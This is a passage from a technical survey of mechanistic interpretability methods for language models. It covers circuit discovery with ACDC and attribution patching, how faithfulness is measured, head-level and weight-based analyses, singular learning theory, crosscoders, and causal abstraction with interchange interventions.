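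Self-repair makes ablation understate a component's contribution. Suppose the name movers contribute 3.0 to the logit difference, and removing them causes the backup heads to contribute an extra 2.8. The logit difference then drops by only 0.2, and a researcher could easily conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Path patching avoids this error because it can measure a head's direct effect on the output without letting later heads react. Wang and colleagues used it to find the name movers before removing them.

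Ablation can also reveal heads that do something else in the intact model. Of the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues selected, four already behaved much like name movers, but two copied both names equally, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. These heads can have a small part in an explanation of how the intact model picks "Mary". But the completeness standard requires predicting what the model will do after an edit, and an explanation that does this has to include them.

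Wang and colleagues guessed, but did not test, that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so favors backups.

### Automated search: ACDC

Tracing the name-mover circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher supplies prompts, a corrupted version of each, a graph of the model and a threshold $\tau$. ACDC then works as follows:

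1. Start with the full graph, $H = M$, at the output node.
2. Take one edge $e$ into the current node, and replace the activation it carries with the one from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the output distribution now is from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
4. Delete the edge for good if the divergence has risen by less than the threshold, $D_{KL}(M \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(M \,\|\, H) < \tau$. Otherwise put it back.
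5. Once every edge into the node has had its turn, move one node back towards the input and repeat.

The circuit consists of the edges that remain after pruning. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 17. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had already found all 68.

The method was less reliable elsewhere. It missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small. On two toy networks built to run a known algorithm, it recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly when it replaced them with activations from corrupted inputs. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the published circuits they used as the correct answers may contain errors.

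Redundancy causes a deeper problem. Suppose either of two edges can carry the signal. ACDC tests the first, measures no effect and deletes it. The second edge is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes such a pair as an OR gate and concludes that greedy searches of this kind recover OR gates only in part. The resulting circuit can be faithful, but which of the two edges it contains depends on the order in which ACDC tested them.

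### Edge attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced a cheaper method, edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the first-order estimate is

$$\Delta m \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

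where $z_u$ is what $u$ writes on the original prompt, $z'_u$ is what it writes on the corrupted one, and $x_v$ is the input to $v$. The gradient, taken on the original prompt, gives the change in the score per unit of change in that input. If $u$'s output changes by 2 along some direction and the gradient there is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. EAP ranks the edges by the size of this estimate and keeps the top $k$. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), attribution patching needs only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass.

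EAP uses a task measure, such as the logit difference, as $m$. The KL divergence wouldn't work because it is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would get a score of zero.

A similar failure can happen to single edges. Suppose the score depends on one activation $z$ through $\min(z, 1)$, and $z$ falls from 3 to 0 on the corrupted prompt. The true effect is $-1$, but the function is flat at $z = 3$, so the estimate is 0. The variant in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over $n$ points on the straight line between the two inputs:

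$$\Delta m \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{\,s' + \frac{k}{n}(s - s')}$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the token vectors of the original and corrupted prompts. In the example the slope is 1 for a third of the way and 0 after that. The average is $1/3$, and $-3 \times 1/3$ gives the correct $-1$.

EAP-IG still scores each edge separately, so the edges it keeps may not connect to each other. On a copying task in Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters, Makou and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 per cent. However, EAP-IG did best on average in a benchmark they cite.

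### How the choice of test changes the score

Measured faithfulness depends on the ablation as well as the circuit. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders examine three published circuits and identify six ways in which ablation experiments commonly vary. They conclude that, under a more precise method, the circuits for indirect object identification and for completing Python documentation are much less faithful than reported.

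Makou and colleagues measured the effect of two such choices. They found that preserving every edge that leaves a selected component, a more lenient test than preserving only the selected edges, raised the accuracy of the same sets of edges by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. They also compared replacement values for activations outside the circuit, using circuits for subject-verb agreement. With activations from corrupted prompts, these circuits kept about 90 to 94 per cent of the model's accuracy on average. With zeros, accuracy fell to between 0.33 and 0.51, no better than guessing between "is" and "are".

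A faithfulness score of 87 per cent from one paper can't be compared with one of 60 per cent from another unless both come from the same test. The low scores from zeroing may also reflect the general disruption it can cause.

### Consistency within a task and specificity between tasks

A circuit that describes how a model does a task should be roughly the same from one example to the next and should differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Earlier work often treated overlap between the circuits for different tasks as a finding about the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), for instance, found that in GPT-2 Medium the circuit for identifying indirect objects shared about 78 per cent of its heads with one for naming the colours of objects, which suggested a common algorithm.

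Alternatively, some components may be necessary for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tried to distinguish the two explanations using five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every component and kept the top 10 per cent as that prompt's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the components found in at least half of these prompt circuits. They did the same with individual MLP neurons, and repeated everything with a second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP).

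Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Li and Subramani measured specificity by setting a circuit's activations to zero and testing the model on 200 new prompts. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit, minus the average accuracy lost by removing each of the other five tasks' circuits.

| Unit and scoring method | Reuse (median) | Specificity gap |
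|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components were stable across prompts, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were less stable across prompts but more specific to their task. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into more interpretable directions, behaved much like the neuron circuits.

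All six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whatever was relevant in each task. These components look general-purpose, which helps explain the overlap and makes a shared component weak evidence of a shared algorithm.

The choice of units probably exaggerates both the consistency and the overlap of circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which one prompt's circuit contains about 23, and MLP blocks make up over 90 per cent of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two such circuits must share most of their members. Deleting nearly all of a model's MLP blocks would damage any task. The result is good reason to distrust circuits drawn at this level, but it doesn't show that the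 model lacks task-specific mechanisms. Addition may even have such mechanisms, since deleting the components found only in its circuit removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

Circuits differed more between scoring methods than between tasks. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Makou and colleagues also cite work by Méloux and colleagues (2025) that found gradient-based scores vary widely from input to input. Differences between the circuits in two papers could therefore be due mainly to differences in method.

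### Different circuits for the same copying

Makou and colleagues kept the task and method the same and changed only the frequency of the words. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target, which is what induction heads do. The words came from one of four frequency bands in the training data, or from a control mixture. In each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC three times per condition, with fresh words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

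In Pythia-1.4B, the edges of circuits from different bands overlapped by only 0.366 on average, but circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385. This gap was statistically reliable in every model and never larger than 0.032. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were also consistently bigger. A researcher who ran the search once per band would see only the low overlap between bands, and might well conclude that rare and common words use different machinery.

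Edges unique to one band improved accuracy on all bands. Makou and colleagues started with the core of edges found in all five conditions, added the edges unique to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band the edges came from and by 0.733 on the others, compared with 0.010 when they added the same number of random edges. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the edges' own band.

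In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy that the strict core lacked. Previous-token heads were strongly over-represented in the core, and in Pythia-1.4B it included all 25 heads with the induction attention pattern. The variation was mostly in replaceable edges around this copying mechanism, as one would expect if the network contains many OR gates and the search keeps one branch of each.

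Reruns on the same band support this reading. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges recurred in all three runs, yet each circuit did about as well on the other runs' prompts as on its own. In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, circuits from different bands again differed in their edges but worked almost as well on each other's bands as on their own. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger in that study.

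### When different circuits mean different mechanisms

Finding broad transfer is informative only if the tests can also detect its absence, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy an answer from the prompt or use a memorised table. Before comparing circuits, they used ablation to confirm in six models that copying depended on attention heads and using the table depended on MLP layers. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789 between runs, compared with only 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. When two conditions use different mechanisms, then, their circuits should differ much more between conditions than between reruns, and the components specific to each condition should help only in that condition.

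Circuits must be faithful for a comparison between them to be meaningful. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores on indirect object prompts for EAP circuits that each contain 5 per cent of GPT-2's edges. The circuit found on two-person prompts scored 0.07 on those prompts, while one found on a variant with filler scored 0.33 on them. With scores this low, a difference between the circuits is evidence about the search rather than the model.

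A circuit can also fail to transfer because it is too small. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits had more edges and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits, so pruning had probably removed too much from the smaller circuits. Adding the missing edges to the smaller circuits tests this. If the edges help on both rare and common words, as they did here, they are not evidence of a second mechanism. For subject-verb agreement, where circuit size did not follow word frequency, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

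Successful transfer is also limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because a large circuit could work in both conditions by containing a different mechanism for each. ACDC also makes one decision per edge for all token positions, so the test could miss a difference in where two conditions use the same edge. Mechanisms can differ even when the set of heads is identical. Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that a name-mover head can carry different internal signals for different prompt templates while keeping its general role. Whether that counts as one mechanism depends on whether the account includes only the name to be copied or also the signal that selects it.

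Some variation between inputs may therefore be real. Sun reports in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that a model's consistency in applying one circuit across inputs can predict aspects of how it generalises. Different circuits are good evidence of different mechanisms when both are faithful under the same test, variation between reruns doesn't explain the difference, and each circuit fails on the other's inputs for reasons other than its size. An independent ablation, like the one in the two-rule experiment, makes this evidence much stronger.

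These checks rely on moving edges between conditions within one set of weights. Two separately trained models do not share a set of edges, because a head's layer and number in one model do not identify its counterpart in the other.

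## Ways to find candidate mechanisms without tracing circuits

A circuit's edges are specific to one set of weights, so studying a mechanism across several models requires another way to find it. Researchers have several methods, but all of them produce candidates that still need testing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes, describes a misleading candidate. When a model was asked to name the colour of grass in one word, two of the active features looked almost the same. Both responded to the word "green" in text, and both promoted green-related tokens. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other left it unchanged. The second feature turned out to concern colour codes. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

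The same notes describe ten groups of such lookalikes, in which another model, Opus 4.7, ranked the features by how likely each was to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the texts that most activate each feature, and 0.355 when also given the tokens each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. In this small sample, descriptions of a feature were therefore a weak guide to what it does.

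Testing a candidate mechanism requires different methods from finding one. Distributed alignment search, for example, needs a candidate first, because it looks for a direction that carries a variable the researcher has already specified.

### Sorting attention heads

The simplest approach is to score every attention head for some behaviour, for example with the induction score, and look at the heads with extreme scores. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that plots all of a model's heads by such scores and shows what each head attends to in ordinary text, and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) has since provided the same displays for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so looking for similar heads in different models now takes little work.

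This method identifies individual heads and relies on the score capturing what each head does. Luger and colleagues found exceptions in Haiku 3.5, where induction heads in early layers mostly match repeated tokens but those in middle layers match more loosely. At the second token of "gleam", one head attends to the line break after "dream", apparently because the words rhyme. It then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. The induction score misses this case because it requires a literal repeat.

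Some heads also do several things. One head, which earlier work identified as measuring the width of a line of text, also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words such as "interpretability". For years, it attends strongly only in the range 1000 to 1986.

Luger and colleagues' most precise result concerns a head that attends between places. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's weights explain this, because its query for a country points away from its keys for that country's cities (an average cosine similarity of −0.47) and is nearly unrelated to its keys for other cities (+0.01). This explains one step well, but the pattern was hard to recognise in ordinary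 text, and they think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places. Even a highly selective attention pattern can also have no causal role in the output.

A second way to sort heads uses only the weights. Each head in GPT-2 small writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and reads its queries, keys and values from other subspaces of the same size. If a later head reads from the directions that an earlier head writes to, the two may work together. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure the overlap as

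$$\mathrm{PK}(S, S') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2$$

where $U$ and $U'$ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, $m$ is their dimension and $\theta_i$ are the angles between them, starting with the smallest. The value is $m$ when the subspaces are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2 small would score about $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$. The older composition score of Elhage and colleagues gives more weight to directions in which the matrices are large, whereas the projection kernel counts all directions equally.

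To compare the projection kernel with the older composition score, Yamagiwa and colleagues used each to rank all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. They then checked whether the top pairs contained the 36 heads that already had labels, mostly from the indirect object circuit. The projection kernel scored 0.395 (area under the precision-recall curve) and the composition score 0.265. A random ranking should score about 0.25, the share of heads with labels, so the composition score was barely better than chance. The projection kernel also did better in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. But it missed some links in the published circuit, and three other similarity measures did better on pairs in which the later head reads its values from the earlier one.

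The method did suggest a new candidate, a head in layer 4 that overlaps with many others and turned out to attend mainly from each token to itself. This result is typical of analysis based on weights alone, which can show that information could pass between two heads, but not what that information is or on which inputs it passes. The measure also ignores MLP layers.

### Watching training

A mechanism that forms during training may leave a trace in the loss. Olsson and colleagues connected induction heads with in-context learning partly because both appeared abruptly in the same period. Most mechanisms don't leave such an obvious trace, because the overall loss averages over many abilities. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) in which the overall curve was smooth, and abrupt gains on particular skills became visible only when the loss was split by type of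 example.

Singular learning theory, which is mainly due to the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a different signal. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which measures how tightly the data pin down the weights near their trained values. Many small changes to a network's weights leave its loss the same. The more such freedom there is, the lower the coefficient. Formally, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, and ignoring a logarithmic factor,

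$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

If a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and its loss is $u^2 + v^2$, the settings with loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc. Halving $\epsilon$ halves the disc's area, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is instead $(u+v)^2$, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the settings form a strip. Halving $\epsilon$ shrinks the strip by only 29 per cent, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds $1/2$ to $\lambda$. A direction in which it rises more slowly, as $u^4$, adds $1/4$.

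The reason to expect a connection with mechanisms comes from Bayesian statistics. With $n$ training examples, a region of weights with loss $\ell$ has a cost of roughly

$$F_n \approx n\ell + \lambda \log n$$

and Bayesian learning favours the region with the lowest cost. Between two solutions with equal loss, the one with the lower $\lambda$ wins, which is why *Patterning* (2026) describes the coefficient as determining which algorithm this kind of learning prefers. As $n$ grows, the first term matters more. A solution with a loss lower by 0.01 and a coefficient higher by 5 takes over at about 4,200 examples. The preferred solution can therefore change suddenly, from a simple one to a more accurate and more complicated one. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, so this is only an analogy.

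In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the local learning coefficient can reveal stages in training. They estimated the coefficient by taking random steps near the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rose on average. In a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, plateaus in the estimates divided training into five stages. The model learned which token tends to follow which in the first stage and longer common phrases in the second. Previous-token heads formed in the third and induction heads in the fourth. Training with other random seeds gave similar divisions.

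This is fairly impressive, because nothing in the estimate refers to induction or to attention heads. But the estimate shows only when in training something formed. Hoogland and colleagues had to use other measurements to find out what it was, and they knew what to look for because others had already studied this architecture.

Susceptibilities are an attempt to say more about where the structure is. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility of a component $C$ to a token $y$ in context $x$ as

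$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\big]$$

Here $\phi_C$ is the rise in overall loss when only the weights of $C$ vary, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that one token, and $L$ is the overall loss. Suppose the random changes to a head that raise the overall loss also tend to make a particular token less likely. The susceptibility is then negative, which suggests that the head helps predict that token.

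Baker and colleagues computed these values for many tokens and every head in another 3-million-parameter model, then looked for the main patterns of variation. The first pattern was nearly the same across heads and related to where words begin and end. The second separated the heads of the known induction circuit from all the others in four seeds, but accounted for only 1.83 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 0.39 per cent in the second. Someone without a list of induction heads might have had little reason to take such a small pattern seriously.

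*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity to group tokens. Grouping 780,000 tokens in context produced 510 clusters for Pythia-14M, such as words that start a sentence or left brackets after a function name. Half of the clusters matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in Pythia-70M, and the clusters remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The agreement between such different methods is encouraging. However, a cluster shows only which tokens the model handles alike, so further work is needed to find how the model handles them.

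Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) make the most careful comparison with a circuit in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They used interventions to identify 26 heads and MLP layers that help Pythia-1B close nested brackets, then estimated a separate learning coefficient for each of the model's 144 components. At the end of training, these estimates ranked the components much as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

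Their results over time are less favourable. They tracked a simpler measure of how steeply the loss rises around a component's weights (half the trace of the Fisher information matrix). Changes in this measure between checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's ablation effect. When they replaced each component's ablation effect with the median effect across the model, the correlation was still 0.50. So the measure mostly follows a model-wide trend and would be a poor way to identify which component has just acquired a function.

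Ji and colleagues also raise a problem for earlier estimates at this scale. With standard settings, the random wandering moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimates no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained model. When they kept the changes small enough to preserve predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly everything. Hoogland and colleagues, however, had reported that curvature statistics missed the stage boundaries in one of their small models. It is still unclear whether the learning coefficient adds much to curvature in a large model.

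### Dictionaries learned on several models

Sparse autoencoders trained separately on two models give two separate lists of features, and someone has to match them. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoids this by learning one list for both models. Given activations $a^A$ and $a^B$ from models $A$ and $B$ on the same text, it computes a single set of feature strengths $f$ and uses it to reconstruct both:

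$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^A_{enc}\,a^A + W^B_{enc}\,a^B + b\big), \qquad \hat{a}^A = W^A_{dec} f + b^A, \qquad \hat{a}^B = W^B_{dec} f + b^B$$

Each feature $i$ has an activation $f_i$, a direction $d_i^A$ in one model and a direction $d_i^B$ in the other. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on $\sum_i f_i(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert)$, which keeps most features inactive. A feature counts as shared if its two directions have similar lengths, and as specific to one model if the length of its direction in the other is near zero.

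*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to three image models. At each training step, the autoencoder encodes one model's activations and learns to reconstruct all three models' activations from the result. Both methods assume that the models represent mostly the same properties, that these properties correspond to directions in activation space, and that a few active directions are enough to describe an activation well.

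The penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. When a property contributes only a little to the activations of model $A$, training may minimise the loss by setting $d_i^A$ to zero, even though $A$ represents the property. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that many features which seemed to exist only in the chat model were present in both. Fixing the average number of active features during training, instead of penalising their strength, greatly reduced this error.

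The opposite mistake is also possible. A joint dictionary can create a shared feature by merging two features that usually occur together, such as the fur and dogs' bodies in Olah and colleagues' example. Training favors the merger because one entry that reconstructs both tolerably well gives a lower loss than two.

Even on a single model, the list of features can change with the sparse autoencoder's random seed, as Biderman and colleagues point out. They cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who trained large autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. A shared entry is worth following up if it reappears after retraining the dictionary and also appears in separate dictionaries for the two models. We still wouldn't know what produces the feature or what uses it.

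### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights that do a network's computing, whereas dictionaries describe only what the network represents. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into parts that must add up to the original weights. Each part should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them on any one input. A part can span several layers, so it does not have to match a head or a neuron.

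The first version was slow and sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces it with a procedure that splits each weight matrix into very simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top}$$

The piece $u_c v_c^\top$ detects the direction $v_c$ in its input and writes the direction $u_c$. A learned function gives each piece an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 on input $x$. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c(x)$ and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A piece with importance 0 must therefore be harmless to remove, wholly or partly, in any combination with other such pieces. This rules out some false solutions in which two pieces matter but cancel each other.

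The main evidence comes from toy networks whose correct decomposition is known. In one that passes 40 features through 10 dimensions, the method recovered a separate piece for each feature. It succeeded where looking at neurons would fail, but these networks are much simpler than language models.

The method assumes that the mechanisms sum to the network's weights and that each input uses few of them. If a network reuses the same weights for most of what it does, such a decomposition may not exist. The pieces the method finds are also small, and a researcher still has to work out which belong together.

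### Training models with mostly zero weights

Another option is to train a network that is easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For a given task, they then removed as many parts of the model as they could while still keeping it good at the task. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss.

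One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An MLP layer detects that the opening mark is a quotation mark and classifies it as single or double. A later attention head uses the detection to find the mark and copies the classification to the end of the string, where it determines the output. The process needs two neurons and one attention head. This account also meets the conditions for a mid-level mechanism.

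However, this describes a model that nobody would otherwise use. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they may solve problems differently. Gao and colleagues therefore trained "bridges", linear maps between the activations of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one. They changed a readable quantity in the sparse model, used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, and checked whether its output changed as expected. It did in several cases, though they call these results preliminary. The sparse model is probably most useful as a source of hypotheses. For example, a researcher could test the two-step account of quotation marks directly in an ordinary model, without a bridge.

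### Dynamical motifs in recurrent networks

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem earlier, with networks that have a state and update it over time. A recurrent network applies the same rule at every step,

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the state and $x_t$ the input. Instead of tracing connections, one can look for fixed points, which are states with $F(h, x) = h$, and ask what happens nearby. If small disturbances die away, the fixed point is an attractor, and the network can use it to hold a memory. A whole ring of such states can store an angle, such as the direction of a remembered target.

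Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. The networks reused a small set of patterns, called dynamical motifs, including attractors, decision boundaries and rotations. Tasks that required memory of an angle used the same ring attractor. In networks whose units were restricted to positive activity, separate clusters of units implemented the motifs, and removing a cluster impaired performance on the tasks that depended on its motif. They describe motifs as intermediate between the neuron and the network, which is close to the idea of a mid-level mechanism.

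The same descriptions also apply to very different systems. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) note that recurrent networks trained to track their position by adding up their movements learn attractors like those in the brains of flies and mammals. They caution that giving a recurrent network an external memory changes which algorithm it learns on some memory tasks, so a motif may recur only among networks of a similar design.

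Transformer language models are a harder case because each layer has its own weights, so a fixed point of one layer need not be a fixed point of the next. The method would be better suited to models that apply the same layers in a loop.

### Which routes yield a process

| Route | What it yields | Process, part or signal |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for head behaviour | Heads with a given attention pattern | Part |
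| Projection kernel | Pairs of heads that could communicate | Part |
| Loss curves and learning coefficient | A time at which something changed | Signal |
| Susceptibilities | Tokens or heads that respond alike | Signal, sometimes a part |
| Joint dictionaries | Features that models may share | Part |
| Parameter decomposition | Pieces of the weights, with the inputs that need them | Part, but one that includes a computation |
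| Weight-sparse training | Small readable circuits | Process, in the sparse model |
| Dynamical motifs | Rules for how a state changes | Process, in recurrent networks |

The two methods that identify a process both depend on a favourable kind of network. The methods that already work on ordinary language models identify parts and signals, and a researcher has to supply the rest of the account. For the head that attends to foreign cities, the researcher would have to propose what earlier layers compute about each city, what the head passes on, and how the output would change if the city belonged to a different country.

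## Causal abstraction: testing a simple account against a network

Causal abstraction is a way to test a proposed account of what a network computes and how it uses the result. The researcher treats the network and the account as descriptions of the same process, with the network far more detailed, and checks whether the same changes have the same effects in both. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* calls this strategy "what-then-where" because the researcher first chooses an algorithm and then looks for where the network implements it.

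### Two routes to one result

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory. A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that sets its value from the values of other variables. A neural network is itself a causal model, whose variables are activations and whose mechanisms are the arithmetic between layers. Here $L$ (low-level) is the network and $H$ (high-level) is the proposed account. If the network adds three numbers, $H$ might need only five variables: the three inputs, one intermediate sum and the output.

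An intervention $i$ overrides the mechanisms of one or more variables and holds those variables at chosen values. $\mathrm{Run}(L_i)$ stands for the values that all the network's variables take under $i$.

An alignment map assigns each variable $X$ in $H$ a group of network variables, $\Pi_X$, and a function that translates their values into a value of $X$. For instance, it might assign three neurons to the intermediate sum and translate the activations (0.2, −1.1, 0.7) into "9". The groups can't overlap, and some network variables may belong to no group. Together, these translations give a map $\tau$ from states of the network to states of the account, and a map $\omega$ from interventions on the network to interventions on the account.

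$H$ is a constructive abstraction of $L$ if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate. On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first and performs it on the account. Intervening and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting and then intervening.

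The equation goes back to Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), who called the relation an exact transformation and allowed more general translations between the two models. Beckers and Halpern (2019) introduced the constructive version, in which each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level ones. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, shows that any such alignment amounts to three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values. For the adding network, this would mean ignoring most neurons, treating three of them as one variable, and treating every activation pattern that stands for 9 as the same value. Each operation discards detail, but if the equation holds, that detail makes no difference to the effects the account describes.

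### A network that adds three numbers

Suppose a network reads three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and outputs their sum. A researcher hypothesizes that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$, and suspects that a group of neurons in a middle layer represents $S$.

The standard test is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it takes on another input:

1. Choose a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6).
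2. Work out the account's prediction. On the source, $S = 9$. Setting $S$ to 9 on the base input gives $9 + 3 = 12$.
3. Patch the activations of the chosen neurons from the source run into the base run.
4. Compare the output with 12.

Step 3 is ordinary activation patching, but the account also predicts the exact output, 12. This is a fairly demanding prediction because the correct answer is 6 for the base and 15 for the source. If the network still outputs 6, either it doesn't use those neurons for $S$ or other neurons carry the same information. If it outputs 15, the neurons probably carry the whole total. Either result is a counterexample to the equation under this alignment.

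A rival hypothesis is that the network first computes $T = b + c$ and then adds $a$. On the source, $T = 11$, so the prediction is $1 + 11 = 12$, the same as before. This pair of inputs therefore can't separate the two hypotheses. The coincidence arises because the first and last numbers both increase by 3. Changing the source to (4, 5, 9) removes it:

| What the neurons carry | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
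|---|---|---|
| $S$, the sum of the first two | 12 | 12 |
| $T$, the sum of the last two | 12 | 15 |
| The total | 15 | 18 |
| Only the first number | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Testing many pairs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the account's prediction:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\,x')} \mathbb{1}\big[\,L_{Z \leftarrow Z(x')}(x) = H_{S \leftarrow S(x')}(x)\,\big]$$

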